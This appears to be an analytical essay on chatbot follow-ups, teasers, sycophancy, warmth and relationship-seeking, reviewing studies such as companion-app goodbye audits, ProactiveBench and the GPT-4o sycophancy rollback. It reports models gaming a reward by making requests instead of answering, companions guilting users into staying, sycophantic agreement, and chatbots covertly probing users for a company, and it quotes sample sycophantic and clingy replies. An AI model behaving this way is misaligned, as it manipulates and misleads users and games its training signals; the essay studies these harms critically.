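Asking for missing details had a clear benefit in a trial of goal-setting. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, randomly assigned 543 UK adults to one of five chatbots. Each person chose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and planned when and how to act on it. The simplest chatbot sent two fixed messages about what makes a good goal and a good plan. The second led people through the steps with a script. The third followed the same script and suggested three examples at each step, based on what the person had written. The fourth followed the script but stayed on each step until the person had supplied everything required, asking, for instance, exactly when they wanted to reach the goal. The fifth combined all of these features. Raters scored the results by looking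 for particular elements, such as a time frame and a measurable outcome.

| Average | Fixed messages | Script | Script and examples | Script and questions | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the goal was (0–4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Quality of the plan (0–4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Commitment to the goal | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

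The questions raised the average plan's score from 2.11 to 3.29, a large gain on a four-point scale. Part of the gain comes from the design, because the chatbot asked for the same elements that the raters scored. The trial therefore shows that people supply a missing detail when a chatbot asks for it, which is the purpose of a clarifying question. It doesn't show that they later achieved more, because Schimpf and colleagues measured everything at the end of a 10-to-15-minute session.

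But people who used the chatbot with every feature were less motivated. They reported a lower intention to act than people who got the fixed messages (p = 0.005), and lower commitment, although the difference in commitment was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). Schimpf and colleagues suggest several explanations, and a developer would respond to them differently. Spelling out a goal may have made people see how much work it involved, in which case the questions helped them, even if some dropped the goal. Or people may have felt that the goal was no longer quite their own, which would be a loss to them. Following the participants for a few months would help to decide between these explanations, because people who had only become more realistic should keep the goals they still intended to pursue.

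In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) also found that models which ask for help more often don't necessarily know when a question is worth asking. They tested 22 models that can process images on questions that the image alone couldn't answer, such as what lies behind a pile of blocks. The models should have asked the user to change something, such as moving the blocks, but most guessed or gave up. Some asked more often and scored higher as a result, since a request could lead to a clearer image. The researchers then replaced the sensible multiple-choice requests with senseless ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. Of six models they compared closely, three mostly stopped choosing requests. The other three, which had asked the most, kept choosing them, and one did so more often (49% of the time, up from 37%). De Min and colleagues conclude that these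 three were avoiding the option of saying they didn't know, without understanding what was missing.

They also trained two models to ask for help, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 or less for a valid request. One model answered 11% of the questions correctly before training. When a valid request earned 0.5 or 0.75, it reached 37% and 39% respectively and made about one request per question. When a valid request also earned 1, the model made 15 requests per question and rarely answered, because a request earned the full reward without the risk of giving a wrong answer and earning nothing. The other model reached 41% with equal rewards, making about four requests per question, so equal rewards don't always stop a model from answering.

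The result comes from small models and image puzzles, but it gives reason for caution about the "user continued" label. That label rewards questions even more freely than De Min and colleagues did, since they required the request to be valid. A developer who trains on the label should reward a question less than the answer it makes possible.

### What offers add

Schimpf and colleagues' tailored examples are the closest thing to follow-up suggestions in their trial. Plans were slightly worse when these examples alone were added to the script, at 1.79 compared with 2.11. The team had planned to test only for an improvement, so this drop couldn't count as a finding. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.02 before correcting for multiple tests, which is weak evidence that the examples made plans worse.

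The team argues that adding suggestions to questions makes it easier for people to revise what they have written. This is plausible, since someone who hears that their goal lacks a measurable outcome may not know what one would look like. But the measurements support this only weakly. Adding suggestions to questions raised the specificity of goals from 3.41 to 3.62 (p = 0.044), a result the team says to treat with caution, and plans didn't improve. The suggestions also came before people had written anything at each step, whereas a chatbot usually makes its offers after it has answered. So the trial is better evidence about examples that steer a person's own writing than about offers of further work.

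Programming tools come closer to the second case. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that monitors a programmer's activity in a code editor and, unprompted, suggests bug fixes, new features or explanations. Each suggestion appears as a one-sentence summary. The programmer can expand it, preview the change in their own code, or ignore it. In a randomised comparison, programmers completed 12–18% more tasks with this assistant than with one that responded only when asked.

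However, people liked the assistant less when it made suggestions more often. The share of participants who preferred it to the ordinary assistant fell by half, even though they still got more done. The finishing test and the endorsement test therefore give different results. The researchers chose the tasks, so finishing more of them may not have mattered much to the participants, and the interruptions broke their concentration. In their own work, they might reasonably choose fewer interruptions over a small gain in speed. So a kind of offer can be useful in a chatbot and still not belong at the end of every reply. A developer should judge how often offers appear as well as what they contain.

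Software companies have met this problem before. Microsoft's Office Assistant, known in English as Clippy, guessed what people were doing in a document and offered help, and many users disliked it. GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types, has been popular, and randomised studies found that it made programmers more productive. Chen and colleagues say that many earlier proactive assistants failed because they relied on preset messages or simple models and couldn't do what users expected. It probably also matters how easy a suggestion is to ignore. A programmer who doesn't want Copilot's next line can just keep typing, while a chatbot's user has to read an offer to know whether they want it.

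These studies support two of the four endings. Clarifying questions get people to supply missing information, and offers of relevant work help people get more done. But both depend on the chatbot correctly judging what the user lacks, and more of either can make things worse.

### Chatbait and the delayed goodbye

In September 2025, Lila Shroff wrote in *The Atlantic* about "chatbait", a word since used for the suspicion that chatbots end their replies in ways meant to keep people talking. The word fits teasers, which hide the one fact the reader wants, as clickbait headlines do, but it is a poor description of an offer to calculate how much paint a ceiling needs.

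Critics can point to a commercial motive for follow-up suggestions. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 for American adults on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and has since extended them to other countries. OpenAI says that ChatGPT produces its answers independently of advertising, but each further message is another chance to show an advertisement. The motive is weaker than it looks, because every message also costs the company money to answer, and subscribers who chat for longer pay no more. The tests in the previous section don't depend on the motive, so they are more useful here than arguments about what companies want.

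Experiments on goodbyes show how strong the effect can be. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They first checked whether people say goodbye to such chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases. At least one appeared in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of chats in the other two sets. The share rose with the length of the conversation, to more than half of the longest ones. So the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, and an app can easily detect it.

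The team then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 1,200 of the companions' replies. In 37% of cases, the companion used one of six tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the companion physically restraining them. Because the simulated user had only a very short history with each companion, people who have talked to one for months may encounter these tactics more or less often. The audit also can't show where the tactics came from. Irvine and colleagues described how Chai trained on engagement labels, and the companies behind the apps all have reasons to want longer chats, but companions may also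 have picked up the tactics from fiction and role-play in their training data.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,300 American adults talked to chatbots. One experiment compared short and long chats before the goodbye, to see whether a longer history changed the effect. The researchers measured how long people stayed after saying goodbye and how many messages and words they wrote. The manipulative replies increased this engagement by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People probably do very little after an ordinary farewell, so even this largest effect might amount to a minute or two.

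The reasons people stayed matter more for judging an engagement label. Statistical tests pointed to curiosity and anger as the reasons, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Some people wanted to know what the companion had been about to say, and others stayed to object. Training on continued chats would therefore teach the chatbot to provoke anger as well as curiosity.

In the last experiment, people judged these replies to be more manipulative, thought the company more exposed to legal action, and said they were more likely to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. They may not act on these stated intentions. The reactions were strongest to coercive or needy language, which suggests that a company relying on complaints would notice a companion that begs users to stay long before one that arouses their curiosity. Teasers in an ordinary assistant also rely on curiosity, so people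 may tolerate them for a long time, and a lack of complaints is poor evidence that they serve users.

### Questions that serve the company

Some questions look like clarifying questions but collect information for someone other than the user. In *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service chatbot to collect information that the company running it wants. In their example, a user of a commodity exchange asks why the price of iron ore is still rising. The chatbot says that prices have been volatile, remarks that the user seems to follow the market, and asks whether they have been tracking inventory levels. The user replies that there is a serious backlog and that consumption is slow. The commodity exchange could use such answers to improve its pricing models.

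At each turn, a small separate model decides whether the chatbot should ask for the information it needs. The model gets a large reward when the user gives the information and a penalty when the user refuses or ignores the question. It also gets a reward for not asking right after a refusal, but a heavy penalty for staying passive two turns in a row. With GPT-4o mini writing the replies, the chatbot got the information in 87% of conversations with simulated users. Those users rejected 25% of its questions, compared with 50% for an existing method of making chatbots proactive.

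Huang and colleagues also report 39.5% fewer turns than the best alternative. This is not necessarily a benefit to the user, because the experiment ended each conversation as soon as the chatbot had the information, so fewer turns mainly means that the company got that information sooner. The evidence from people is slight, since only six took part and the other 1,200 users were simulations.

This kind of question passes the declining test, at least at first, because the user can refuse and the chatbot then backs off. It does badly on endorsement, since the user has no idea why the chatbot is asking. The lower rate of refusals doesn't settle whether users mind, because well-timed questions may be harder to recognise as questions for the company's benefit. OpenAI's rule against pursuing goals that a chatbot's instructions don't entail wouldn't prevent the practice, because here the company's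 instructions do entail it. The company could fix the problem by having the chatbot explain that the exchange uses such answers to set its prices. Some users would still share what they know, and their willingness would then be evidence that they endorse the question.

### Teasers in ChatGPT in March 2026

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to the model that most people used in ChatGPT. In its release notes, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), uses "dead ends" in a passage about needless refusals and long warnings, not about replies that leave the user nothing to respond to. In the example there, a user wants help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, opens with what it can't help with. The new one agrees to help, gives the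 formula for an arrow's range and asks real clarifying questions about the distance and the type of bow.

The endings of the post's other examples are more mixed. One user asks which signing of the baseball offseason was the biggest and why it matters for the sport's long-term outlook. The older model ends by offering to say whether the deal helps competitive balance or quietly undermines it, which is close to what the user asked. The new model offers to explain why the offseason felt quieter than expected, and calls this an interesting signal about what comes next. Both offers begin with "If you want, I can also", and both are mild teasers by the definition used here, since each hints at a point the chatbot could have put in the answer. Another user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the new model promises "a sharper take" before asking which of four problems the person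 has. This is a genuine clarifying question, but it is partly worded like a teaser.

OpenAI chose these answers to show the model at its best, so it presumably didn't regard the endings as a fault. The answers also show that such endings predate GPT-5.3 Instant. The endings may have become more common with the update, but OpenAI has published no counts that would show whether they did.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*, a short news summary, reports that people on Reddit and similar forums complained that the prompts were annoying and served engagement, and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Forum posts come mostly from people annoyed enough to write them, so they show that some users were irritated but not how many.

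On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to improve the tone of follow-ups and reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving three examples: "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Particle.news presents the update as a response to the complaints. That is likely, although OpenAI's note doesn't mention them. The timing doesn't show that the 3 March release created the problem.

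The second and third phrases are better evidence of a teaser than "If you want." They announce information without giving it, and a chatbot seldom has a good reason to use them. "If you want" introduces useful offers just as naturally, as in "If you want, I can work out the ceiling too." A developer who searches for that phrase will catch good offers, and a chatbot can drop the phrase but keep the teaser, for example by asking whether the user is curious about something. OpenAI didn't explain in the update how it measured the change, so we can't tell whether either of these happened.

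In May, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant and said that the new model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Unnecessary questions are the right ones to cut, but OpenAI again didn't say how it decided which ones were unnecessary.

In October, the company tried a different approach in Codex, its tool for programmers. After Codex responds, a suggested next message may appear in the box where the user types. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion and edit it before sending, or type something else. The feature is on by default, but users can turn it off. Because the suggestion is separate from the answer, ignoring it takes almost no effort, as with Copilot. But the suggestion is written in the user's voice, and a programmer in a hurry may send a request they wouldn't have thought worth making.

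### Signs to check in the logs

A reviewer can learn a lot about a chatbot's follow-ups from its logs if they look at what happened after the user replied. Each sign below misses something, and several of these gaps make teasers look better than they are.

| Sign in the logs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| How often users accept the offer | Whether the offer appeals to them | Curiosity and politeness also produce a yes, so a good teaser scores well |
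| Whether users use the result of an accepted offer | Whether the extra work had value | Use outside the chat, and offers whose value lies in the conversation itself |
| Whether the reply after a "yes" contains only what the chatbot could have said before | Whether the offer was a teaser | Tutoring and stories, where the wait is part of the point |
| Whether the user's answer changes the next reply | Whether the chatbot needed to ask | Questions that usefully rule something out, such as an allergy |
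| Whether the chatbot repeats an offer after a refusal | Whether users can decline | Users who are tired of the offers but never say so |
| Whether the chatbot asks for more after a goodbye | Whether it delays leaving | Most departures, since users usually leave without saying so |

Use is the best of these signs, because it measures a benefit and a teaser can't easily produce it. Since June 2026, for example, paid ChatGPT users who have connected an email account have been able to send messages from the chat. If the chatbot offers to draft a reply to a landlord and the user sends the draft, the offer was of some use. If the chatbot offers flashcards, the logs can show whether the user ever practised with them. Edits are also a clue, because a user who rewrites most of a draft got less out of it than one who changes a word.

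The logs won't show whether the paint calculation was used, though, because the user reads the figure for the ceiling and goes to the shop. A developer who rewarded only visible use would favour offers of documents and code over offers of advice, and the chatbot would start producing files where a sentence would have been enough. Asking a small sample of users a day later whether they had used the answer would fill part of this gap. Even an answer that was used may not have helped, since the landlord may have taken the letter badly.

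Refusals are harder to detect than acceptances. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of proactive AI help for programmers, offers one way to count them. The researchers logged 1,004 interactions between programmers and the AI, and recorded a disruption when the AI stepped in uninvited and the programmer turned aside to look, found the contribution unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it. Programming tools make this easy to track because people reject or reverse specific changes. In a chat, people mostly reject an offer by writing about something else or leaving, but someone who does either may still have been glad to see the offer. A reviewer can therefore learn little from one ignored offer. But a user who has ignored the last twenty offers of the same kind probably doesn't want them, and the chatbot should make fewer.

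The findings of De Freitas and colleagues are a reason to check for anger separately. A reviewer can read a sample of the messages that follow a teaser or a delayed goodbye and count those that object to it. Searching for words such as "stop" or "just tell me" would find some of them, but it would miss sarcasm and the many people who are annoyed but answer anyway.

A developer can't tell from logs what users would have done without the offer, but can find out by hiding it in a random tenth of chats, chosen before the chatbot replies. If users who never saw the offer to calculate ceiling paint often ask about the ceiling anyway, the offer saved them some typing. If they don't ask, and a day later haven't complained about missing paint, most of them didn't need it. The most worrying result would be users who come back after a trip to the shop to ask about the ceiling, because then the calculation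 should have been in the original answer.

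## Judging warmth

Warmth is harder to isolate than a follow-up suggestion. A reviewer can delete a suggestion and see how the reply reads without it, but warmth runs through the whole reply and often comes with sycophancy or relationship-seeking. Warmth concerns tone, sycophancy concerns content, and relationship-seeking concerns the bond the chatbot invites. Engagement labels can reward all three, and much of the research mixes at least two of them.

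### Four replies to a failed driving test

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed their driving test for the third time. They think the examiner disliked them, but mention that the report lists the same fault as before, missed mirror checks.

| Kind | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "The same fault came up in all three tests, so the examiner probably isn't the cause. Practise mirror checks before you rebook." |
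| Warm | "I'm sorry, a third time is hard. The same fault came up in each test, though, so it probably wasn't the examiner. Some practice on mirror checks could fix it." |
| Sycophantic | "You obviously drive well. It sounds as if the examiner had decided before you started the car." |
| Relationship-seeking | "I was hoping you'd tell me first. I hate seeing you hurt, and I'll still be here when other people let you down." |

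The warm reply gives the same judgement and advice as the neutral one. The sycophantic reply may lead the user to pay for a fourth test. The relationship-seeking reply presents the chatbot as someone with feelings who is more dependable than other people, though it makes no claim about the test. Each trait can also occur alone. For example, "Your assessment is correct, and the examiner was at fault" is sycophantic without being warm.

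When a reply is hard to classify, a reviewer can ask the chatbot the same question without the user's opinion or mood and compare the two answers. If the judgement and advice match, the warmth affected only the tone of the original reply.

Researchers define warmth in different ways. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They trained models to express empathy, write informally and use validating language, which is close to agreement.

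### Why engagement labels mix them up

Feedback labels can make warmth look popular when users are responding to something else. In a made-up example, users put a heart on 3% of the replies that agree with them and 1% of those that correct them, regardless of tone. There are equally many replies of each kind, but 80% of the agreeing ones are warm, compared with 20% of the correcting ones. As a result, 2.6% of warm replies get a heart, compared with 1.4% of neutral ones, so warmth looks nearly twice as popular although it had no effect.

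With enough warm corrections in the data, a reward model could learn that users give hearts for agreement rather than warmth. But warmth shows in a few words, while recognising unjustified agreement requires knowing whether the user was right. The reward model will therefore probably attribute some of the effect of agreement to tone, which may partly explain why training on hearts made Meta AI more cheerful. If a developer then penalised warmth, the chatbot would become colder but still agree too much.

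Asking people to rate a chatbot's empathy doesn't fully solve the problem of judging its warmth. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compares chatbot and physician replies on an online forum. Raters found the chatbot's replies more empathetic, and those replies contained more validation and reassurance. But they also contained more medical information and more encouragement to follow up, and they seemed less hurried. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Raising competence from minimal to medium increased people's sense that the chatbot understood them by about one point, as much as the same step in warmth did. So a high empathy score may reflect the chatbot's warmth or its competence.

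### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that memory of earlier chats sometimes made the problem worse.

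Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to check this against, and it released the model based on the favourable results. The live test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

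OpenAI withdrew the update not only because its compliments were annoying but also because the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which the company regarded as a risk to users' mental health. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that OpenAI had not treated the problem as a reason to block the launch. Making the model less friendly would fix the wrong trait, because a cool reply that endorses a reckless plan does the same damage.

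### What a warm tone adds

The best evidence that warm chatbots help comes from studies of loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. The effect recurred over a week of use, and feeling heard explained it best. Warmth probably helps people feel heard, but so does a reply that addresses what they said.

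Trials of therapeutic chatbots also find benefits, though they test the whole treatment, not tone alone. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with the chatbot Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the Therabot group. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, lists earlier studies in which Woebot (70 people, two weeks) and Tess (75 people) reduced depression and anxiety. Vecchione and colleagues caution that company employees with a financial stake ran several of the early studies in this field. The effects on behaviour look smaller. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots improved health behaviours by about a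 tenth of a standard deviation and had no significant effect on people's confidence in their own abilities.

Studies that change the manner of the chatbot come closer to the question:

- **Quitting smoking.** According to *New Doc on the Block*, a scoping review, people in one study formed stronger intentions to quit with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing than with a neutral one. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change without judging them, so it alters the questions as well as the tone.
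- **Learning.** *MathBuddy* (2025) describes a maths tutor that adapted to students' emotions. Students tried it with and without this feature and rated the experience better with it, but a better rating doesn't show that they learned more.
- **Disclosure.** *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites a study in which people disclosed more to empathetic agents than to factual ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions made people only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, on a 100-point scale. Their comfort was already high with every version, averaging 68.

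People can think well of an adviser without taking the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided on a donation to charity after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They judged the model more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. The experiment didn't compare tones, but it is a reason not to treat trust as evidence of influence.

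Tutors' corrections show what kind of warmth experts find lacking in a chatbot. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by an AI model called LearnLM. Changes to persona or tone made up 19.5% of their edits. Tutors added personal touches that depended on knowing the student, such as recognising one they had already helped twice. One tutor said that the model's emojis came across as fake and that students noticed.

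### Does warmth make answers less accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by training models to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 conversations with people, in a warmer style with the same meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten text, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

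The warm versions made more errors, and the gap depended on what else the user's message contained.

| Message | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question from a user who expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question from a sad user | 11.9 |
| Question with the user's wrong answer | 11 |
| Question with a wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

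In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says how sorry it is and agrees. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation go together in the human writing that models learn from, because people soften hard truths to protect relationships. If so, training a model for one also trains it for the other.

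The main alternative explanation is that any further training damages a model. To test this, the team rewrote the same data in a cold style and trained three of the larger models on it. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models, so the warm style was the more likely cause in these models. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

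Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on different versions of it, including a neutral one that left the tone unchanged. Neutral training alone substantially reduced accuracy. One model lost 27 points on school maths problems after neutral training and 23 after warm training. On the four kinds of question Ibrahim and colleagues used, the warm-trained models did better than the neutral-trained ones in seven of twelve comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

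Both sets of results may be right. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used. Ibrahim and colleagues also saw general damage in their smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on a broad knowledge test, and they ran the cold-style check only on larger models. In small models, general damage from training could hide an effect of tone. The reply also leaves the claim about sycophancy largely untested. One of its models already gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly have made it worse.

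Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests better. One version was warm everywhere. The other varied its tone, with direct answers for maths and logic, professional ones for medicine, firm ones for users with wrong beliefs, and warm ones for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the version that was always warm scored 9 to 23 points below the untrained model for all three models. The version with varied tone lost 6 and 8 points in two models and gained 20 in the third. These results fit poorly with the paper's title, because warmth everywhere still reduced honesty after the team had improved the match between training and tests. They do support the paper's advice to fit the tone to the task, although part of the benefit must come from content, since the firm examples taught the models to disagree.

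Instructions alone can prevent some of the accuracy loss that comes with warmth. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm throughout, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it had its best trivia score and lost almost no accuracy in maths. But sycophancy stayed at 77% or more under every instruction in the two models they tested, so it needs a separate remedy.

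In one case, warmth training protected users. When the researchers added expressions of emotion to medical questions, one model's accuracy without warmth training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. With warmth training, its accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%. A distressed person still needs an answer to a medical question, and a model trained on little emotional language may not give one.

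Warmth is also hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score that measures whether wording is more typical of a friend or mentor than of a stranger or examiner. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of several replies to the same question and ranked the replies by those ratings. When the automatic score was used to compare two replies, it matched the ranking only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. Human raters did confirm that Ibrahim and colleagues' models sounded warmer. But a developer who trains on such a score may get a chatbot that talks like a friend when users wanted one that talks like a kind doctor.

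### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the central experiment on warmth because it varied the dose and followed people for a month. Their chatbot ran on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Such a model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the team looked for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. Training adjusted a list of numbers v, called a steering vector, so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely. During a conversation, the chatbot's internal state h then becomes

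h + λv

where λ sets the dose. The trial's five versions had doses from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the change as roughly proportional to λ, and the replies stayed coherent. Users also couldn't talk the chatbot out of its setting, as they often can when a written instruction sets the tone.

Besides humour and personality, the dose includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. In the driving-test example, turning λ up moves the chatbot towards both the warm reply and the relationship-seeking reply. It also made this model more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Most other test scores, including those for knowledge and truthfulness, stayed within 2 to 5% across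 the trial's range. This bears on the dispute about accuracy, because the team had changed no weights and so couldn't have caused the general damage that Shi and colleagues describe.

**Wanting and liking.** Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they were each week that the conversations had ended. As described earlier, average liking and wanting diverged for the relationship-seeking versions, and they also diverged in many individuals. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less, while 14% showed the healthier pattern of liking it more but wanting it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into the first group. When people also talked about personal matters, it was one more for every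 11.

The 23% is hard to interpret by itself. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and some of that sadness is ordinary regret that something is ending. People's ratings also vary from week to week, so some people would fall into each group by chance. The comparison between versions is more reliable, since all participants faced the same ending.

**Wellbeing.** People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the benefit shrank over the weeks. After a month, the estimated difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. People assigned to talk about personal and emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional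 health than those assigned to discuss government policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

**Dose.** Appeal, attachment and the wish for more all peaked at λ = 0.5, so a developer who adjusts a chatbot's manner until users rate it highest is likely to land near the dose that attaches them most. The strongest dose put people off. Only five doses were tested, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

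**Intention to seek AI companionship.** People who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 5.83 points higher, out of 100, than people who had used cold versions on how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after accounting for their answers before the trial. Some of the gap may come from people whom the cold chatbot discouraged. In a separate trial, with 1,506 people who had only one session, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. The figure measures a stated intention, which isn't harmful in itself, because someone may reasonably want company from a chatbot after finding out what it is like. The worry is that people came away wanting more of something that had not measurably improved their lives.

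### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

Averages can hide the users whom warmth affects most. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of over 3 million conversations with a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most almost never had conversations with emotional content. The top tenth had them regularly, and for a few people they made up more than half of all conversations.

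*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also describes the trial, in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, an engaging voice or an emotionally distant voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. By the end, people were on average less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. People who spent the most time using it reported more dependence and less contact with others, but lonely people may use it more.

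After adjusting for time spent, Phang and colleagues found less loneliness and dependence with either voice than with text. People who had started out highly dependent also improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This looks like good news for warmth, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Time spent is partly a result of the version people got. The most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging manner keeps some people talking for longer and that harms them, adjusting for time removes part of the harm from view.
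- The first measurement of dependence came at the end of week one, so any dependence that formed in the first days counted as the starting point.
- Of 2,539 people who joined, only 981 finished. Those who disliked the chatbot or felt worse may have left.
- Text was not a neutral comparison, since ChatGPT showed more emotional cues in text than in the engaging voice.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about tone. It is stronger evidence that a small group uses chatbots very differently from everyone else, so a reviewer should examine the heaviest users separately.

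### People with few alternatives

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who already used general chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. Over six months, some also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a second interview. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. They valued immediate replies, low cost and the absence of judgement. One said they couldn't pay $200 for therapy, and another didn't want to tire friends with constant complaints.

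Participants also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks. One could not remember how the dependence had begun and noticed it only when a conversation upset them. A study of eighteen volunteers can't show how common these experiences are. Because all of them were current users, it also leaves out people who tried a chatbot for support and gave it up. Interviews can't show that training for engagement produced the behaviour, although the paper's title implies that it did.

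The interviews complicate the test of reflective endorsement. These people had thought about the chatbot's influence and kept using it, but this may not mean they approved of it, since one of them plainly wished for a person to talk to instead. Their choice shows that a warm chatbot was better than what else they could get. Making the chatbot colder would take away support without making therapy any cheaper. A better response is to keep the kindness and remove what makes a chatbot compete with other people, such as claims that it cares more than they do.

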